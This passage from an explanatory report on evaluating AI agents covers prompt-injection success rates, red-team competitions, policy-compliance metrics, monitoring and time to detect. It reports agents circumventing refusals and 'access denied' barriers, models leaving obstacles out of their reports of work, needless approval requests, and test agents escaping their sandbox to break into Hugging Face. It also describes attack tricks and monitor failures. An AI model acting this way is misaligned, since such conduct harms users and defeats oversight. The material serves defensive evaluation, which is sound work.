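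This requirement lowers the ASR considerably. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the ASR of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful actions met those conditions, so its ASR of 0.5% corresponds to a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If a company's assistant pays a thief, the company loses the money whether or not the reply conceals the payment. The company should therefore count every harmful action as a success for the attacker, and record concealment separately because it affects how soon somebody notices.

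Attackers in the competition saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because GPT-Red later broke many more scenarios on GPT-5.1. The number of attempts also varied between models, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the attack success rates, since most models faced a similar number of different attackers.

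#### Which attacks carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

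A thousand attacks that work on a weak model may hardly test a strong one, so an evaluator who borrows attacks from another test should check which models they originally broke. However, the set included only 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, so the evidence about the strongest models rests on few examples.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of this selected set, five times its rate in the open competition, because the set contains only attacks that had worked on some model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, failed on 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many attacks did not work again when the researchers repeated them on the same model. A single run is therefore weak evidence about an attack, and each attack needs several runs.

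### When thousands of successes are one attack

Developers use collections of successful attacks to report how thoroughly they have tested an agent and to train it to resist attacks. *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, provides evidence that a larger collection is not necessarily better. Zorz (2026) drew attention to this evidence in a November news report, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

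He and colleagues ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. The highest attack success rate was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

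The likely reason is that an automated attacker rewarded for every success keeps repeating a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools include features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy its variety feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

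To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack misled the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies accounted for attacks from a different source. If a tool kept discovering new tricks, its grade should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early stages. A third tool, which the researchers rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60.

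The evidence that a larger collection can make a model less safe is weaker. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and the larger collection did worse in three of the four combinations. But each test had only 40 cases. The main result was 19 cases against 11, and the other three were 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. As Zorz notes, simple attacks had also already succeeded in those 40 cases on the untrained model. It is safer to conclude that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much a tester has covered.

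The same problem affects the competition. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks with a method that catches only identical texts, so an extra comma would make a copy count as new. They later found a group of 63 successful attacks, all from one participant, that differed in only a few words. All 63 used the same idea, a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with special controls, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because one idea can produce many successes, a test report should give the number of distinct strategies and of scenarios broken alongside the number of successes.

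### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can send ten emails needs only one to work. ASR@k measures this as the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p in every scenario and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

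ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Real scenarios are rarely equally hard. If scenario i has its own probability p_i, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each scenario first and then take the average over all n scenarios:

ASR@k = (1/n) × the sum over i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The order matters a great deal. Suppose two agents are each tested on 100 scenarios, and attacks on each agent succeed in 1% of attempts on average. Attacks on the first agent succeed 1% of the time in every scenario. Attacks on the second succeed half the time in two scenarios and never in the other 98.

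| Attempts per scenario | Risk spread evenly | Two scenarios at 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |

A test with one attempt per scenario would not distinguish these agents, but they need different treatment. The second agent's owner can look for what the two bad scenarios have in common and perhaps block it. The first agent's owner has no such pattern to look for, and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in almost any scenario.

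For a given average ASR and independent attempts, ASR@k is highest when every scenario has the same chance of being broken. When the chances differ, more of the extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that have already been broken or never will be. Published results show how ASR changes with repeated attempts. CAISI tried each of five attacker goals 25 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from Gray Swan broke that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, the rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200.

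| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25 attempts | 57% | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | 17.8% | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The simple formula is roughly right for ten attempts, but for a hundred it predicts that almost no scenarios will hold, when more than a third did. The attempts may not have been fully independent, which could explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others. An evaluator who wants ASR@100 has to measure it, or at least test each scenario often enough to estimate how likely a single attempt is to succeed there.

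Repeated runs also allow a better estimate than putting each scenario's observed success rate into the formula. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 20 runs of a scenario and the evaluator wants ASR@15. With p at 5%, the formula gives 54%. The better method is to calculate the chance that 15 of the 20 runs, picked at random, include the successful one, which is 75%. This method is right on average over many scenarios, while the formula tends to give estimates that are too low.

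ASR@k can't exceed k times the single-attempt rate from the same attempts, however the risk is spread, so comparing the two can catch figures that don't belong together. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a success rate of about 5% for its search attack on GPT-5 and about 30% with four independent attempts. Four times 5% is only 20%, so the two figures must measure different things.

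The formula also assumes that an attacker doesn't learn. Sending the same text again may achieve little if the agent behaves almost identically each time, and 15 rewordings of one trick may be little better. An attacker who studies each failure can raise the chance of success over successive attempts. The search attacks in *PIPETTE* had about 250 tries per case, each building on earlier ones, and a case counted as broken if any try worked. *PIPETTE* reports an ASR of up to 10% for these attacks on the models trained with its own method. Comparing this 10% directly with the ASR for a single fixed text would make those models look less resistant than they are.

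The threat model should determine k. For the invoice assistant, k is ten because the attacker sends ten emails. If each email had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the attacker would get at least one payment 18% of the time. An attacker who could post on a public web page that the agent reads every hour might have hundreds of chances. A company that blocks a sender after the first suspicious message reduces k without making the model more resistant.

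### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains two results for indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an external test, Gray Swan estimated the ASR@15 at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first result could suggest that the problem is nearly solved, and the second that a persistent attacker can still succeed in about one scenario in twelve.

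The attack success rate over 15 attempts can't be calculated simply from the resistance per query. A resistance of 99.79% means that the attack succeeds in 0.21% of queries. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate over 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.9979^15, or 3.1%. That is well below the reported 8.5%, and uneven chances would only lower the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation starts from 3.77% and gives 44%, well above the 27.0% that Gray Swan measured. Because the result is too low for one model and too high for the other, no simple correction would fix the calculation.

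It is just as hard to work out a single-attempt rate from a multi-attempt one. A rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts could mean a single-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6%, if all scenarios were equally hard, to 8.5%, if 8.5% of scenarios always failed and the rest never did. That whole range is well above the internal 0.21%. OpenAI also plots Gray Swan's results for one and ten attempts, which show how fast the risk grows with more attempts on that test.

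The two figures differ because the tests were different. The internal test used attacks from GPT-Red and averaged over every query. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train GPT-6 Astra, so the model had been trained against this kind of attacker. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its public competitions, gave the attacker several tries per scenario, and averaged over scenarios. Its test was on a version of the model with safeguards switched on. Between the two models, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18 in the internal test and about three in the external one. Both results show a real improvement, but a buyer who expects strangers to attack the agent should give more weight to the external result.

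Even the external result doesn't show what would happen if attackers worked on GPT-6 Astra directly. The 1,810 attacks came from competitions held in the first half of 2026, before the model's release, so they are a static test of it. The test is demanding because people wrote the attacks and they had already worked elsewhere, but nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-6 Astra responded.

Figures from other developers need to be read the same way. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest ASR yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but that ranking predates GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder mentions rates as high as 92% on Gray Swan's attacks for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. This doesn't conflict with Gemini 3 Pro's 16% in the rerun of the competition's attacks, which used a different set of attacks and tried each one only once.

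The kind of work the agent does can matter as much as the number of attempts. In results VentureBeat took from the Claude Opus 4.6 card, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, safeguards reduced the rate of success within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that plans to let an assistant click through its bank's website could not judge that risk from the coding result.

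## Measuring whether an agent keeps to policy when it uses tools

An attack success rate doesn't count the rules an agent breaks when nobody is attacking it, so policy compliance must be measured separately. The evaluator turns each rule into a test that can be run on a log, applies it to many runs, and divides the number of violations by a suitable total. In the worked example below, the same twelve runs give a violation rate of 3% or 27%, depending on the total used.

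### Turning a written rule into a test

Suppose that after Monday's thefts the company adds a rule that payments above 500 euros from its euro account need approval. Any employee would understand this, but a program can't check it until someone has specified which action the rule governs, what condition allows that action, and which log entries count as evidence.

- Governed action: any call to the payment tool for more than €500.
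- Condition: before the call, the finance controller approved a payment of that amount to that account for that invoice, and no earlier payment has used the same approval.
- Evidence: the payment call, with its amount, account, invoice number and time, and the matching entry in the approval system.

Writing the rule out this way exposes gaps in the original sentence. If the assistant pays a €900 invoice in two instalments of €450, both calls pass the check, so the company has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole invoice. It also has to choose an exchange rate for invoices in dollars. It should answer such questions before the test, because an evaluator who answers them afterwards may be swayed by what the assistant did.

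Evidence of whether an agent kept to policy should come from the payment and approval systems, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final answers, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the two newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

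Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose logging each call's time, the tool's name and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the arguments. A hash can show that two amounts are identical but not whether either is above €500, so the log must also record the amount itself to check this rule. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise against letting the system under test grade itself, and suggest that people recheck 10–20% of the automatic verdicts.

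The evaluator must also decide whether to count a forbidden call that the payment software blocks. The calculations below count every attempt, which measures the agent alone. Counting only completed payments would measure the agent and the software together.

### Which rules a program can check

A program can check some rules by comparing a single tool call with a record. To check that the assistant pays only into registered accounts, the program compares the account in each payment call with the register as it stood at the time of the call. If the program uses today's register instead, it will wrongly clear a payment to an account that someone added later.

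The approval rule depends on the order of events, so the program needs the history of the run as well as the payment call. An approval doesn't count if it arrives after the payment or if the controller has withdrawn it. OpenAI tested how its always-on agents, called dots, respond when permissions or the scope of a task change partway through. They behaved correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. In the four runs where they didn't, the boundaries of the task were partly ambiguous.

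Other rules require judgement. The company may forbid paying a disputed invoice, but the only sign of a dispute might be an irritated exchange of emails. A person or a language model then has to read the run and decide, and the evaluator should measure how often two judges agree. These rules should be scored separately from those a program can check, since a judge's mistakes could outnumber the violations that the program finds with certainty. Sometimes the company can avoid the need for a judge by changing how it works. If staff mark disputed invoices in the ledger, a program can check the rule from a single call.

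### One log and seven scores

Suppose the evaluator gives the invoice assistant four tasks, runs each three times, and checks only the approval rule. Every run takes ten tool calls.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a supplier's question | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Pay one invoice for €320 | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Pay one invoice for €900 | Completed | Completed, with 1 unapproved payment | Completed |
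| Pay four invoices for €700 each and send receipts | Completed | Completed, with 3 unapproved payments | Not completed: all four paid with approval, but no receipts sent |

The log contains 12 runs, 120 tool calls and 15 payments above €500. The assistant made four of those payments without approval.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 4 / 12 | 0.33 |
| Runs with at least one violation | 2 / 12 | 16.7% |
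| Violations per action | 4 / 120 | 3.3% |
| Violations per opportunity | 4 / 15 | 26.7% |
| Runs completed | 11 / 12 | 91.7% |
| Runs completed without a violation | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| Tasks completed without a violation in all three runs | 2 / 4 | 50% |

#### Violations per action, per opportunity and per run

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the rate per action the Out-of-Role Action Rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that its role does not permit. It is easy to compute, but extra harmless calls lower it. If the assistant made 20 calls per run instead of ten, perhaps by looking up every supplier twice, its rate would halve to 1.7% even though it made the same four unapproved payments.

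The rate per opportunity avoids this by counting only the occasions on which the agent could have broken the rule. Opportunities are easy to count for payments but hard to count for a rule such as "do not disclose confidential information". One solution is to start every run at the opportunity. OpenAI did this in two tests, run at the models' highest reasoning setting:

- In the first, a second model had just refused to let the agent carry out an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
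- In the second, the agent had just met a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low.

In OpenAI's broader workplace tests, described below, the rate of "circumventing restrictions" was 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The tests differ in several ways, but these rates may be lower partly because agents seldom met a barrier in the broader tests. A buyer who saw only the 0.4% could therefore underestimate how often the agent circumvents a barrier when it meets one.

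The share of runs with a violation depends on run length. OpenAI also gave dots chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. Moderate overstepping, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of chains of seven tasks and 19.7% of chains of twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the 8.6% rate would imply a risk of about 1.3% per task and 14% per chain of twelve. The observed 19.7% suggests that the agent also became less careful about its limits as the chain grew, although chance could account for some of the difference.

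#### Completing the task without breaking a rule

An agent can follow every rule by doing nothing, so an evaluator needs a score that also requires the agent to complete the task. ST-WebAgentBench, a 2024 test of web agents from IBM, introduced "completion under policy", the share of tasks the agent completes without violating any applicable rule. Across the three agents in the published results, completion under policy averaged less than two thirds of the ordinary completion rate. In the log above, completion under policy is 75% and the ordinary completion rate is 91.7%.

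This measure treats a run with one unapproved payment the same as a run with three. It suits a buyer who wants to know how often the assistant can do a job properly, but the company's auditors will also want to know the rate of unapproved payments per opportunity, and probably the amount of money involved.

#### Consistency over repeated runs

The assistant handles the same kind of invoice every day, so the company also needs to know whether it gets the job right every time. tau-bench, Sierra's 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. ASR@k, by contrast, requires only one successful attack in k attempts.

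With n runs of a task, c of them successful, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If success means completion under policy, the four tasks in the log have 3, 3, 2 and 1 successes in 3 runs each.

- pass^1 = (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 75%
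- pass^2 = (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 58.3%
- pass^3 = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%

In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of tau-bench's tasks, and its pass^8 (the chance of completing the same task in all of eight runs) was below 25% on the retail tasks. By August 2025 GPT-5 completed 96.7% of the telecom tasks in the successor, tau²-bench, but that figure is for single runs. If GPT-5 had the same independent 3.3% chance of failing each task on every run, its pass^8 would be only 76%. It would be higher if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks.

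tau-bench's own success check is also an imperfect measure of compliance. It mainly compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that skips a required confirmation but makes the right change can still pass. An evaluator who wants to know how consistently an agent follows policy should calculate pass^k from completion under policy, as above.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

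The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. Agents worked in realistic versions of email, messaging, web browsing, project-management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but agents could complete every task safely. A "misaligned outcome" was an unintended consequence such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

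OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, the part of the agent's instructions that lists when it must stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
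| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the policy, the overall rate fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With it, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. The first comparison shows how well each model judges for itself when to stop and ask, since only the second involves a written rule about approval.

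The policy's effect differed by type of harm. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but GPT-6 Astra's rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A possible explanation for the lack of improvement is that an agent usually knows when it is about to buy something, but may share a file without noticing that it contains confidential data, and so not realise that it should ask first.

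GPT-6 Astra's lead also varies across the categories in the breakdown. With the policy, another older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had almost the same rates for unauthorised transactions (4.6% against GPT-6 Astra's 4.3%) and data exfiltration (4.6% against 4.5%). But its rate for unauthorised communication was much higher, at 6.6% against 1.4%, and its overall rate was nearly twice as high, at 5.7%. A company that mainly wants an assistant to pay invoices would gain less from switching to GPT-6 Astra than it would expect from the overall rates.

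The overall rate depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's rate for unauthorised transactions without the policy was 6.8%, twice its overall rate. This would be impossible if both were shares of all tasks, so the rate for each type of harm must be calculated from a smaller set of tasks, probably those that gave the agent a chance to cause that harm. A test with more purchasing tasks would have produced a higher overall rate for the same model.

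#### How large the improvement is

OpenAI's separate announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports a larger improvement. On an internal test of the hardest business scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and 74.7% lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the system card's figures without the policy, the rate was 82% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the 89% must come from a different set of tasks or a different version of the model.

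| Test | Reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Hardest business scenarios | 89% |
| Workplace tests, no policy | 82% |
| Workplace tests, with policy | 63% |
| Simulated coding work of OpenAI's staff, more serious misbehaviour | 53% |

The coding tasks are the closest to ordinary work, and they show the smallest improvement. Even the 53% may overstate it. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these tasks by reading the model's written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the system card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of these coding runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work.

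The severity threshold also changes the rate. OpenAI later tested dots, with the same underlying model, on a harder selection of the workplace tasks and with a confirmation policy written for them. It reported an overall rate of 0.84%, which covers only severe misalignment and so is not directly comparable with the 3.0% in the table.

### Agents that refuse or ask too much

The workplace table shows only bad outcomes, so an agent that asked for approval before every click could score 0% throughout. Adding a completion rate would reveal an agent that refuses to work, but not always one that asks too often. If the finance controller approves every request promptly, the assistant will complete all its tasks and break no rules, but it will take up much of the controller's day.

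Needless approval requests therefore need a separate rate, with its own denominator. In the invented log, the assistant made three payments of €320, none of which needed approval. Suppose it asked the controller about two of them. Its rate of needless requests would be 2/3, or 67%, alongside its 26.7% rate of unapproved payments above €500. The assistant would be asking about the wrong payments, so changing only how often it asks would not be enough. A change to its instructions that lowered one rate by raising the other might not be an improvement.

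OpenAI measured both kinds of error for Auto-review, the second model that approves or refuses some of an agent's actions. To test whether it refuses what it should, OpenAI edited records of real work by its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of a message that gave permission. It made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of problem. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Each case changes the result for its kind by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between kinds mean little.

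To estimate how often Auto-review refuses requests needlessly, OpenAI replayed 5,000 unedited requests and measured how many it refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so this rate may overstate needless refusals. An evaluator could get a better estimate by also showing the reviewer the original version of each edited case. A reviewer that refuses both versions is being cautious without taking the permission into account.

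An agent can also have a low violation rate because it does less. OpenAI repeated its "access denied" test while telling GPT-6 Astra how much simulated time it had. The model tried to get round the barrier in 17.2% of runs when told it had four minutes and 15.0% when told it had a year. OpenAI warns that the lower rate may reflect less effort rather than more respect for the warning, because the model spent less simulated time on the tasks when it had a year.

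### What a rule-based checker can verify

The program that scores the logs can also check each call as the agent makes it. It can check the approval rule exactly. If every payment passes through it, it will catch every payment above €500 that has no matching approval, whatever led the agent to make it.

Checkers are much less dependable when their rules identify attacks by typical sequences of calls. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, derived eight such rules from attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo. Each rule looked for a certain kind of call followed within five steps by another. The rules caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and deriving new rules from attacks on the Gemini model did not help. Zhang also had to switch off two of the eight because they fired too often on ordinary tasks. A company should therefore write rules that specify what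 the agent may do where possible, and test any rules about suspicious sequences on the model it uses.

Even an exact rule covers only the calls that the checker sees. If the assistant can also run commands on a computer, it might reach the bank through a script, and a checker attached to the payment tool would record nothing. The checker also has to treat the entries in the approval system as valid. A hijacked assistant could ask the controller to approve €8,400 for a regular supplier and give the thief's account as the supplier's new bank details. If the controller agreed, the approval would match the payment, and the log would show compliance with the approval rule. Only the separate check against the register would catch the payment.

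## Defining and recording the time to detect misbehaviour

A log can show that the invoice assistant made an unapproved payment, but the company also needs to know how long it took anyone to notice. The time to detect runs from the start of the misbehaviour to its detection, and an evaluator can reasonably choose among several moments for each. Depending on those choices, the time to detect for one company in a July 2026 intrusion ranges from almost zero to about 90 days.

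### Seven times to write down

An evaluator can avoid most of this ambiguity by recording seven times for every case. Readers can then calculate whichever interval they need.

| Time | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Onset | The agent's first action that breaks a rule or serves an attacker |
| First observable trace | The first log entry that could have revealed the problem |
| First alert | The first warning about the behaviour, from software or a person |
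| First human look | Somebody examines the alert or the agent's activity |
| Correct recognition | Somebody understands what the agent is doing and that it is unacceptable |
| Decision to stop | Somebody with the authority to do so orders a halt |
| Agent stopped | The agent can do no further harm |

The evaluator has to decide what counts as the onset of misbehaviour before looking at the results. For the invoice assistant, onset could be the moment it reads the hidden text or the moment it makes the forbidden payment. These moments are seconds apart if the assistant pays at once, but three days apart if it saves the instruction in a notes file on Friday and pays on Monday.

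These times don't always come in the order of the table, because a person may notice something before any software does. Reports use "time to detect" for at least four intervals:

- Onset to first alert measures the monitoring as a whole, including any gaps in what it logs.
- First observable trace to first alert measures the detector alone, because a detector can't react before there is something to react to.
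- Onset to first human look also includes the time an alert waits for someone to read it, which may be a whole weekend.
- Onset to correct recognition also includes the time people spend working out what the alert means.

The record should give the source and precision of each time. If a report gives only a date, any interval calculated from it is uncertain by a day.

### Minutes, steps, tool calls and harm

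On the Monday of the thefts, the assistant paid out $42,000 in the 90 minutes before the bookkeeper raised the alarm. If the ten emails had arrived one minute apart instead of twenty, all ten payments could have gone out by 09:21, and the same 90-minute delay would have cost $84,000.

Minutes alone are a poor unit because they don't show how much the agent did. An evaluator can also count steps, which are rounds of the agent's loop, or tool calls. One step may contain several tool calls. Either count makes it easier to compare a monitor's performance on fast and slow agents. If the assistant worked at a steady pace on Monday, it made roughly 200 tool calls before the alarm.

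Harm done matters most to the company but is often the hardest to measure. Lost money is easy to add up, but the harm from a leaked password depends on what somebody later does with it. Clock time is still necessary because staff need time to read an alert and act on it, however fast the agent is. A report should therefore give both clock time and the number of tool calls, and include harm where the evaluator can measure it.

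### One intrusion, timed by two companies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the times of many of the events to the minute, in UTC. The account of the final action on 13 July comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

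| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | OpenAI's agents find a way to reach the internet through an internal service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some disallowed internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the same service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff investigate and let the test run continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the service fails |
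| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on those systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face has cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
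| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises its next alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face |

#### OpenAI's time to detect

The table below gives the interval in days from four possible onsets to four events that could count as detection. Where OpenAI gives only a date for the event, the interval is a range.

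| Onset | Alert, 27 June | Incident opened, 5 July | Alert, 19 July | Link made, 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First internet access, 26 May | 31.2–32.2 | 40.1 | 53.7 | 54.2–55.2 |
| Administrator access, 26 June | 0.2–1.2 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 23.2–24.2 |
| Internet access after repairs, 8 July | – | – | 11.5 | 12.0–13.0 |
| Hugging Face data obtained, 11 July | – | – | 8.3 | 8.8–9.8 |

Other definitions of onset and detection give more extreme answers. If the team's observation in late May counts as detection, OpenAI noticed the first internet access almost immediately. If onset is the first file that agents are known to have written to the internal service, on 20 April, the 19 July alert came 90 days later. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, which is true but fits the 11 July onset much better than the earlier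 ones.

The earliest known onset can also move earlier as investigators search further back. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts the first sign of trouble on 8 May. OpenAI's technical report adds the file from 20 April. Anyone quoting a time to detect should therefore say which version of the timeline they used.

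The alert on 27 June came no more than about a day after the agents gained administrator access. Investigators correctly concluded that agents in a hacking test were passing messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A faster detector would probably not have changed that advice. The alert came about two weeks before the agents took any data from Hugging Face, so the serious failure was in the decision about how to respond. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

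Whether the 19 July alert detected the intrusion at Hugging Face is also debatable. The alert concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says did not contribute to that intrusion. By then, the intrusion had been over for almost six days. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. As Willison recounts, the link emerged only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. On a strict definition, OpenAI's monitoring never detected the intrusion, and the entry for "first alert" should be "none".

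#### Hugging Face's time to detect

Hugging Face has not published a clock time for its first alert or for when it recognised the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". If that means no earlier than Monday 13 July, detection came between midnight and 14:14 that Monday, because the last recovered action followed the cut-off.

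| Onset | Shortest time to detect | Longest time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| First recovered action, outside Hugging Face, 9 July, 02:28 | 93 h 32 min | 107 h 46 min |
| First internal data obtained, 11 July, 04:38 | 43 h 22 min | 57 h 36 min |
| First command on production systems, 11 July, 16:07 | 31 h 53 min | 46 h 7 min |

On 9 July the agents were still working on another company's systems, where Hugging Face could hardly have detected them, so its own time to detect is about two days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to distinguish the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the shorter time the agents spent inside its systems.

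The first alert probably came well before Monday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of Hugging Face's security software had produced signals, but nothing connected them or raised their priority during the attack. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This should shorten the time before a person looks at an alert, but it will not help with signals that the software rates too low.

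A log can also contain a trace that isn't readable. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. An evaluator who sets the "first observable trace" at the first encoded entry is assuming that a tool could decode it, and should state that assumption.

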